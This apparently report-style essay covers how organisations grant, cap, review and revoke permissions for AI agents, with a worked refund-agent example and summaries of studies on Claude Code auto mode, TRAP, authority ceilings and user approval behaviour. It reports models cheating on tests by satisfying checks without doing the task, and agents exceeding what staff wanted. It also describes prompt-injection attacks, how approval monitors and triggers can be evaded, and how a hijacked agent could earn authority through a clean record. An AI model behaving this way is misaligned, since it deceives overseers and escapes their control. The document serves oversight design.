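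An incident makes it more likely that the agent is incompetent, so it raises the expected rate of future errors even when errors are independent. Only further work without errors can reverse that increase, and waiting doesn't help. So a temporary problem calls for a pause and a repair, while an incompetent agent calls for a narrower permission or none. The spacing of errors can help tell the two apart, because a temporary problem produces errors close together and then stops. Serious errors are too rare to show this pattern, so the shop should log small ones as well.

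### Taking control back and returning it

Yan and colleagues' results on switching control between an AI and a human all come from a simulation. A project can run cheaply under an AI or, at higher cost, under a human who uses AI help and can check the work. A policy trained by trial and error sets how readily control switches, based on when past incidents happened, with older ones counting for less. After incidents, the policy puts the human in charge more quickly. In quiet periods, it checks less and hands the work back to the AI more readily.

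When the AI began in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout (higher is better). When the human began in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over. A version that knew how many incidents had happened, but had no record of when, scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than never handing over. Knowing when incidents happened was therefore useful in this simulation. But the simulation assumes that incidents cluster, that human checking weakens the clustering and that the supervisor sees every incident immediately.

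The right amount of human control also depended heavily on the settings. When the AI started in charge, the human was in charge 46% of the time. That share fell to 1% when the clustering was half as strong and rose to 74% when it was 50% stronger. With the original clustering, the share was 76% if the human cost 25% less and 14% if the human cost 25% more. The shop is unlikely to know the clustering strength or the human's cost that precisely for its own agent, so it can't take a timetable from the simulation. The policy also controls only how soon a handover is likely, and Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may need an immediate override.

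### Cutting at once and restoring slowly

Bayes' rule alone gives the shop a reason to cut permissions quickly and restore them slowly. If we ignore clustering and again assume that a good agent makes a serious error every 500 days and an incompetent one every 20, the incompetent agent is 25 times as likely to make one on any given day. A serious error therefore divides the odds that the agent is competent by 25, while a clean day raises them by about 5% (a factor of e^0.048). It takes 67 clean days to make up for one serious error.

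In the earlier example, a first incident on day 100 left the shop's belief at 0.83. With these figures, the full permission is better than one with the $4,000 refund cap only when the belief is above 0.97, so the shop should bring back the cap and lift it after another 41 clean days. After a first incident on day 5, the belief is too low even for the capped permission.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule that builds in the same asymmetry directly. The rule, called TRAP, gives the agent one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. At each interval it calculates a readiness score,

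0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk,

and the levels change at scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The rule then applies the first of these steps that fits:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, cut authority at once to the level that the score now supports.
2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, add one to a count. When the count reaches three, raise authority by one level and start the count again.
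3. Otherwise, leave authority alone and set the count back to zero.

An agent at level 3 whose score drops from 0.60 to 0.30 falls straight to level 1. To get back to level 2, it must score at least 0.40 three times in a row.

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move authority in either direction. They ran both on 100 simulated traces in which conditions worsened suddenly, stayed bad for 20 intervals and then recovered. TRAP cut authority in the same interval as the decline on all 100 traces, while the symmetric rule typically made its first cut two intervals later. Once conditions began to recover, TRAP started restoring authority after 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule, but it more often did so while trust was still low.

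Then they spread the same decline over several intervals. This table shows for how many of the 20 bad intervals each rule left authority higher than the score supported:

| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

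The score fell by about 0.3 in every case. When the fall took ten intervals or more, no single step was larger than 0.10, so TRAP never cut authority. It did slightly worse than a permission that never changed, because it had sometimes raised authority before the decline began.

The traces are artificial, with no agent behind them, and the score itself defines how much authority is too much, so the numbers do not measure harm. But the failure follows from TRAP's rule whatever the data, because TRAP cuts authority only when the score falls quickly, no matter how low it gets.

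A threshold should therefore compare the agent with a fixed standard as well as with its last reading. In the earlier example of autonomy time, the quality of the refund agent's written explanations started at 0.76 and fell by 0.002 a day. A rule triggered by a drop of 0.05 since the previous day would never be triggered. If the same rule compared quality with the level at the last review, it would be triggered after 25 days, and a fixed minimum of 0.70 would be reached after 30.

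Shihab and colleagues suggest adding to TRAP a trigger based on the score's level, but have not tested it. If the trigger waited as long as the symmetric rule does, it would probably still leave authority too high for about half of a gradual decline. A shorter wait would help, but it would also cut the authority of more agents that had merely had a few poor readings.

The shop's belief is based on all the evidence so far, so small bad signs add up. But the belief can change too slowly if the shop assumes that the agent never changes. After 300 clean days, the odds that the agent is competent are about 1.8 million to 1. If the agent then became incompetent overnight, it would take four serious errors in quick succession, costing $40,000, to bring the shop's belief that it is competent down to 0.82. A long record prevents overreaction to one mistake, but relying on it becomes dangerous once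 the agent has changed.

### Which changes a permission survives

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that a permission should state from the start which kinds of change it survives. They call this list the transition envelope. If a change outside the list occurs, the system suspends the permission before the agent's next action and asks the principal what to do. They describe six kinds of change, which might look like this for the refund agent:

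| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier installs a new model | Assess the agent again |
| Tools and access | The agent can now issue gift cards | Recalculate what it can do, and narrow its scope if necessary |
| Delegation | The agent passes foreign-language claims to another agent | Give the other agent only what that job needs |
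| Stage of the job | The agent moves from proposing refunds to paying them | Require approval for the new stage |
| Trust in outside content | Text from a customer's email ends up in the agent's saved notes | Track where the notes came from, and review large refunds |
| Controls around the agent | Somebody turns off the log or the payment limit | Stop until somebody outside the agent's control approves |

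Suspension depends on whether the agent is still the one the shop assessed, not on whether it could now do more damage. If the supplier switches to another company's model, the shop has not assessed the resulting agent, even if its powers are unchanged. Conversely, an agent that moves from drafting refunds to paying them can do far more harm, although its model and tools are the same.

The list should be neither too strict nor too loose. Ending a permission after any change would stop the agent each time it saved a note, but ending it only when the agent's tools change would leave it in force after the model is replaced. Two changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, a problem that Zhang and Zhang leave unsolved. The system can react only to changes it detects, and a supplier may replace a model without telling anyone, so the shop's contract should require notice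 of model changes.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the principal also sets a ceiling on the agent's authority when granting the permission. Below the ceiling, the system can reduce that authority at any time but can expand it only on specified evidence. If a proposed expansion exceeds the ceiling, the agent gets only the part within it, whatever the evidence. Only the principal can raise the ceiling, by granting a new permission.

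They prove that the agent's actions then stay under the ceiling, however much the agent changes. The proof is a chain in which each item lies within the next:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current authority ⊆ ceiling.

The monitor enforces the middle link by refusing any request outside the agent's current authority, and the rule for expanding authority guarantees the last link. The chain also requires that every action pass through the monitor and that the agent be unable to alter the monitor. An agent that delegates work must not pass on more authority than it has.

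The weakest claim is probably that an action does no more than the request states. Suppose an update to the payment system makes each refund also send the customer a $20 voucher. The monitor correctly approves a request for a $50 refund, but the shop gives away $70. Zhang and Zhang show that if the monitor's information about the agent's tools is out of date in this way, there is no limit on how many effects can get past the ceiling.

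The theorem also applies to each action separately. Each of a hundred $4,000 refunds is within a $4,000 ceiling, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. The model can include a maximum number of actions, but the principal has to choose both that number and the ceiling.

An excellent record shouldn't raise the ceiling, because the agent helps to produce the record. If clean refunds are enough to earn more authority, an agent that an attacker has taken over can process clean refunds until it has earned all the authority available. Before that happens, the shop may have given the agent only a small part of that authority, but the guarantee covers the highest level the agent can earn, so there is no guarantee if that level has no limit.

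A clean record can still help the shop decide how much authority to allow below the ceiling, because an incompetent agent doesn't plan its errors. To guarantee that a lower limit holds against an attacker, the shop has to add a condition the agent can't meet by itself, such as a manager's signature or a test that someone else runs. The patient thief in the earlier example could get a $4,000 cap removed after 53 clean days, but not if removal also required a manager's signature.

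Zhang and Zhang also warn that authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence of past success never disappears. They suggest withdrawing any authority the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. For example, if the refund agent has approved nothing above $4,000 for two months, its cap could automatically return to $4,000. This doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because an attacker could earn the authority back. But in the meantime, the agent has less power to misuse by accident.

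### Evidence that no longer applies

Shajari also keeps the agent's authority below a fixed ceiling, but sets how much it has by the evidence that currently supports it. The scheme separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. A test of version 17 of an agent may be genuine and up to date, but still be weak evidence about version 18. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, during a severe market disruption, a trading agent that was tested in calm markets loses the right to trade alone but may keep the right to recommend trades.

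A change outside Zhang and Zhang's list suspends the whole permission. Under Shajari's scheme, the system reassesses how much authority the remaining evidence justifies, which could be all, some or none of the old authority. Shajari describes three policies a principal can adopt for when an agent learns or its model changes. The principal can limit the agent to making recommendations until new evidence arrives, let it keep only the powers whose evidence still applies, or let it keep all of them if the old evidence explicitly covered the new version.

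Keeping only the powers that current evidence supports suits the refund agent. If the payment system itself blocks refunds above $4,000, evidence that the block works still applies after the model changes, while the agent's record of spotting fraud may not. The shop could let the new version work under the cap straight away and wait for new evidence before lifting it.

Shajari also deals with actions the agent has prepared but not yet carried out. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the number to every approved action. If the agent's authority changes while a refund is in the queue, the numbers no longer match, and the payment system sends the refund back for a new decision.

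Shajari has tested the scheme only on a trading prototype with a simulated broker. The scheme requires someone to have stated what each piece of evidence depends on, which is easy for a payment block and hard for a fraud record. It also treats evidence as either applying or not, but the record of an agent's old version is usually partly relevant to the new one.

### Records age in both directions

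An old record can make an agent look worse than it now is. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A manager who rejected an agent after trying it in March would be relying on outdated evidence by October. Refusals should therefore expire too, especially because an agent can't show that it has improved at work it isn't permitted to do.

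Part of the increase may come from easier tasks rather than better agents, as with the refund agent's easy claims. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate also varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models, so a good record in one job is weak evidence about another.

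An old record can also make a new version look safer than it is. The security company Gray Swan measures how often models cheat by satisfying a check without doing the task. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports. If a vendor moved its agent from the first model to the second, perhaps to save money, the agent could cheat far more often while its name and vendor stayed the same. Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that even low rates matter, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work.

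Sometimes, though, the old version is a good guide to the new one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in tests on cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed cheating largely to how developers train their models. A shop should therefore expect more of an old record to carry over when the supplier has made a small update than when it has switched to a model with different training.

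Comparisons between versions must also use the same test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test but had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test. A supplier that quoted CheatBench for its old version and Gray Swan for its new one could appear to show a large improvement when there was none.

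### How much of a record should a new version inherit?

Return to the two-grade example, in which a competent refund agent makes no serious errors. After 60 clean days, the odds that the agent is competent are 20 to 1, a belief of 0.95, and the shop has lifted the refund cap. The supplier then replaces the model. Let *s* be the chance that the new version is exactly as competent as the old one. If it isn't, the shop knows no more about it than about any new agent, and its belief is 0.5. The belief after the update is then

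*s* × 0.95 + (1 − *s*) × 0.5.

With *s* = 0.7, this gives 0.82, or odds of 4.5 to 1. An agent starting from nothing would reach those odds after 30 clean days, so the new version inherits half of the old one's record. The cap should go back on, because full scope is better only above odds of 14 to 1. Other values of *s* give these results:

| Chance that competence carries over | Belief after the update | Clean days inherited | Further clean days before the cap is lifted |
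|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 46 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 30 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 20 | 33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 53 |

A longer record would hardly help, as with a vehicle that moves to a new environment. Even if the shop had been certain that the old version was competent, its belief after the update would be only 0.85 with *s* = 0.7. That is odds of 5.7 to 1, equivalent to 35 clean days.

The same reasoning can justify giving a failed agent another chance. Suppose the old version made a serious error, so the shop's belief in it is zero. With *s* = 0.7, the shop's belief in the new version is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, below the cut-off of 0.2 for a capped permission. But if models have improved enough that the shop would now give an unfamiliar agent a 70% chance of being competent, rather than 50%, the belief is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, just enough for a capped trial.

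Frequent updates reduce the time a good agent works at full scope. If the supplier replaces the model every month and *s* is 0.7 each time, the agent starts each month at a belief of about 0.82 and needs 23 clean days to get the cap lifted. It then works at full scope for only the last week of each month, however long the monthly replacements continue.

The shop can shorten the wait by testing the new version on old claims before it goes live. The new version decides each claim without paying anything out, and the shop compares those decisions with what it now knows about the claims. The test should include every claim that turned out to be fraudulent. If good results raised *s* from 0.7 to 0.9, the wait under the cap would be 16 days shorter. Old claims contain only the frauds that people tried on the old version, so even a perfect result shouldn't raise *s* to 1.

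## How people and organisations set permissions in practice

The refund shop works out in advance how many clean days an agent needs before removing its cap. In practice, most people and organisations probably decide by intuition. The best records of what they do come from programming, where someone running a coding agent may have to decide dozens of times a day whether to let it run a command or change a file.

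### Do users learn to trust an agent?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

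Anthropic attributes the gradual rise in auto-approval to growing trust. In its view, new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Under the theory, a principal should similarly widen a permission as the agent's clean record grows and keep watching for incidents.

But the figures may compare different people. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users auto-approve everything from the first day and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, 40% of the users who get there will be auto-approvers, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem.

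Some users may also be changing a default that never suited them, as Anthropic acknowledges, and others may have got into the habit of not reading the prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. About a third also said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably understate their carelessness.

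Even users themselves find it hard to tell whether they approve an agent's requests because they have learned that it is competent or out of habit. One interviewee stopped caring about requests because the agent kept asking for similar things. A hundred requests approved unread are evidence of competence only if a mistake would have come to light anyway. In programming it often would, because a test fails or the program crashes. Anthropic warns that users may change their behaviour more slowly, or in different ways, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

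The rise in interruptions is evidence against pure habit, since people who interrupt an agent must be paying it some attention. It is weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more input. Some interruptions can come too late to prevent harm, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

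The results from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence of learning. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled as it worked more freely, with the average number of interventions per session falling from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and better models may explain some of the change.

Users do not clearly start over when the model changes, the way the refund shop does when it restores its cap. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they rose smoothly across model releases. If users had become more cautious after each release, the stretches might have temporarily shortened, though greater capability could have hidden this effect.

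Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Users are not necessarily wrong to hold back, since some ability normally goes unused while they learn how competent an agent is. The refund shop, for example, keeps even a competent agent under the cap for its first 53 days because it cannot yet tell that the agent is competent.

### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The value of a review depends on how much less often the reviewer approves bad requests than good ones.

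Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

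The principal learns very little from such a reviewer's approval. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and reviewers approve 97% of the harmless requests and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About one in 1,120 of the approved requests would still be dangerous. If reviewers approved both kinds equally often, the review would provide no information, but it would still take time and leave a record suggesting that somebody had checked.

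With reviewers like these, the refund shop would lose money on its agent. If a $400 review had a 13.6% chance of finding the delivery-charge fault, the best interval between reviews would fall from 20 days to about five, and reviews and faults together would cost $148 a day, more than the $100 a day the agent saves. At $400 each, reviews have to catch at least 28% of faults for the agent to be worth keeping.

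The square-root rule also assumes that staff review equally well however often they do it, but the testers got worse as they saw more prompts. Suppose the shop's staff check all 100 refunds each day, catching 17% of the errors in the first 50 and 5% in the rest, an average of 11%. If they checked only the ten riskiest claims and caught 17% of the errors there, they would catch as many errors overall, provided those ten contained about two-thirds of all errors.

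Asking users to approve larger decisions may help too. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Perhaps they read plans more carefully than single commands, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

Requiring approval for every action can also leave an agent unchecked, because too many prompts can drive users to switch them off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

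### Automated approval

In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most of its other Claude apps. Large companies had to opt in at first.

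Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it let through. Having the testers check every command as well would have raised the block rate only to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the agent, and an agent that rarely stops to ask gets more work done. It reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment may also have made people look worse than they are. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Repeated harmless prompts had also given them little reason to expect a dangerous one, though this is true of real users as well.

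The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but real agents can also do harm with commands that look reasonable. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the company's staff wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The checker often identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic said then that auto mode could not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

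Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose different modes for different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the systems flag, so flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower its percentage without making it any safer.

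In a separate test, the outside company Trajectory Labs tried to take over agents running in auto mode by hiding instructions in the material they read. It ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 1 in 240 with 95% confidence. But repeats of the same attack are much alike, and counting only the 72 different attacks gives a bound of 1 in 24.

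### When an agent asks for too much

In the theory, an agent's mistake is evidence about everything else it does, so the principal should cut its permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when an agent asks for data it doesn't need. About 200 people responded to 20 imaginary requests from a personal assistant, five of which included unnecessary data. For the correct requests, 83% of people chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74% for the flawed ones. The share who chose "never share" at least once was 68% for the correct requests and 79% for the flawed ones.

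The first change may be partly because people had only five flawed requests in which to choose "always share". Having so few requests should also have raised the proportion of people who never chose "never share". That proportion fell instead, which is better evidence that people noticed the mistakes. But they may have objected only to the unnecessary data. The comparison does not show whether a flawed request made them trust the assistant less with the next correct one.

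People also shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was needed, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't.

They were better at matching permissions to the stakes. On average they chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers, nearly all of whom were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions. More than half said they would never give it administrator rights. In both studies, people limited scope much as the theory recommends, which is easier than judging every request well.

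*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could use such limits to protect themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

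| Design | People | Excessive actions blocked | Approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Model screens actions first | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| User sets rules in advance | 35 | 40% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32). The gap with the screening model was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

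The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then mostly approved the requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. For private data, "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

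Yan could not determine why people who had set rules approved more readily. One possible reason is that those with "never" rules, who were probably more cautious, weren't asked. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even counting actions decided by a rule, 60% of excessive actions went ahead in the group that set rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to the protection a design provides.

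The screening model sent all seven excessive actions to the user, and users still approved nearly half of them. The prompts used the same wording as in the other groups, so a clearer warning might have helped. Anthropic's auto mode first blocks such actions instead of asking the user, which protects users even when they aren't paying attention.

Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake, and the study's four broad categories may have made "ask" look like the only sensible choice. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. But among the participants originally assigned at random, the gap between those who set rules and those who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

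Software could instead learn a user's preferences from past decisions. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85% accuracy. But the model predicts what users would choose, and users often share too much. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a stable preference. A system that learned from a tired programmer's last 50 clicks could grant a standing permission because of a lapse of attention.

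### What organisations do with access

In *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises companies that run agents on its cloud service to review high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones. High-risk agents include those that can change production data or have broad permissions. AWS advises against reviewing agents only once a year or only after an incident, and against using the same interval for every agent. It also recommends sending an immediate alert when somebody changes an agent's permissions, and checking the findings of automated checks every week.

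This agrees with the square-root rule, although the rule also calls for longer intervals when reviews cost more. AWS's reviews, however, mainly concern access rather than competence. They compare the permissions an agent has with those it has used, and remove any it does not need. Such a review might show that the refund agent has never used its permission to issue gift cards, but not that it cannot recognise a fraudulent claim, so the shop would also have to check a sample of refunds.

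Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes standing permissions for routine work and single-task access when the stakes are high. An agent could qualify for a standing permission with a safety certificate or a high enough reputation score, while critical tasks might also need human approval. That approval is useful only if such tasks are rare enough for people to examine them properly. An agent would also lose its tokens if its reputation dropped suddenly, but this trigger, like TRAP's rule for cutting authority, could miss a slow decline.

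Granting access task by task requires a person or a system to decide what each task needs. The NIST draft on agent identity leaves this problem open. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a small language model that predicts, from a task's description, which of 15 permissions the task requires. The agent then gets only the predicted permissions that its department may use.

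Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission one to three points according to its risk. Department limits alone removed 28% of the points that an agent with every permission would have. Adding the task predictions raised this to 84%. The measure counts every refusal as an improvement, even when the agent needs the permission, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed.

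None of the versions met Noyan's standard for practical use, which was that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they need and that average precision be at least 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

The tasks were synthetic, none was an attack, and no agent carried them out. Noyan envisages permissions that expire with the task, but the test measured only which permissions each task received, so it does not show how much safety comes from the expiry. An agent that handled 100 such tasks a day would also need 23 extra approvals, so staff might start approving requests without reading them.

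Task-by-task access, like a short-lived token, does little to protect against incompetence. Whenever a claim comes in, the small model will predict that the refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, however badly the agent handled the last hundred claims.

A principal also needs to be able to act on what a review finds. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed in 2026, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others updated their rules from users' choices and gave users no way to reverse the update. The five commercial agents they tried were generally better. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, old sessions kept their access to folders, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it inside the app. A default expiry date would at least have ended that access eventually.

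### Where the intervals come from

None of these sources uses measured costs or error rates to set a permission's term or a review interval, and AWS gives no calculation for its weekly figure. Under the square-root rule, a weekly check would be best for the refund agent's delivery-charge fault if each check cost $49. That could plausibly pay for someone to read an automated report, but not for a $400 review. For full reviews, AWS says only that their frequency should match the agent's risk.

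Anthropic has more of the necessary data, because it has measured how often people and its automated check miss dangerous actions. It used those results to choose who should approve each action, not how long a permission should last. It doesn't explain why auto mode allows three blocks in a row or 20 in a session before going back to the user, although its error rates could help to set such limits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 1,000 harmless actions would produce four mistaken blocks on average. Twenty would be very unlikely if false alarms were independent, so an agent that reaches that limit has probably been attempting things it should not, or repeatedly taking a kind of harmless action that the checker misjudges.
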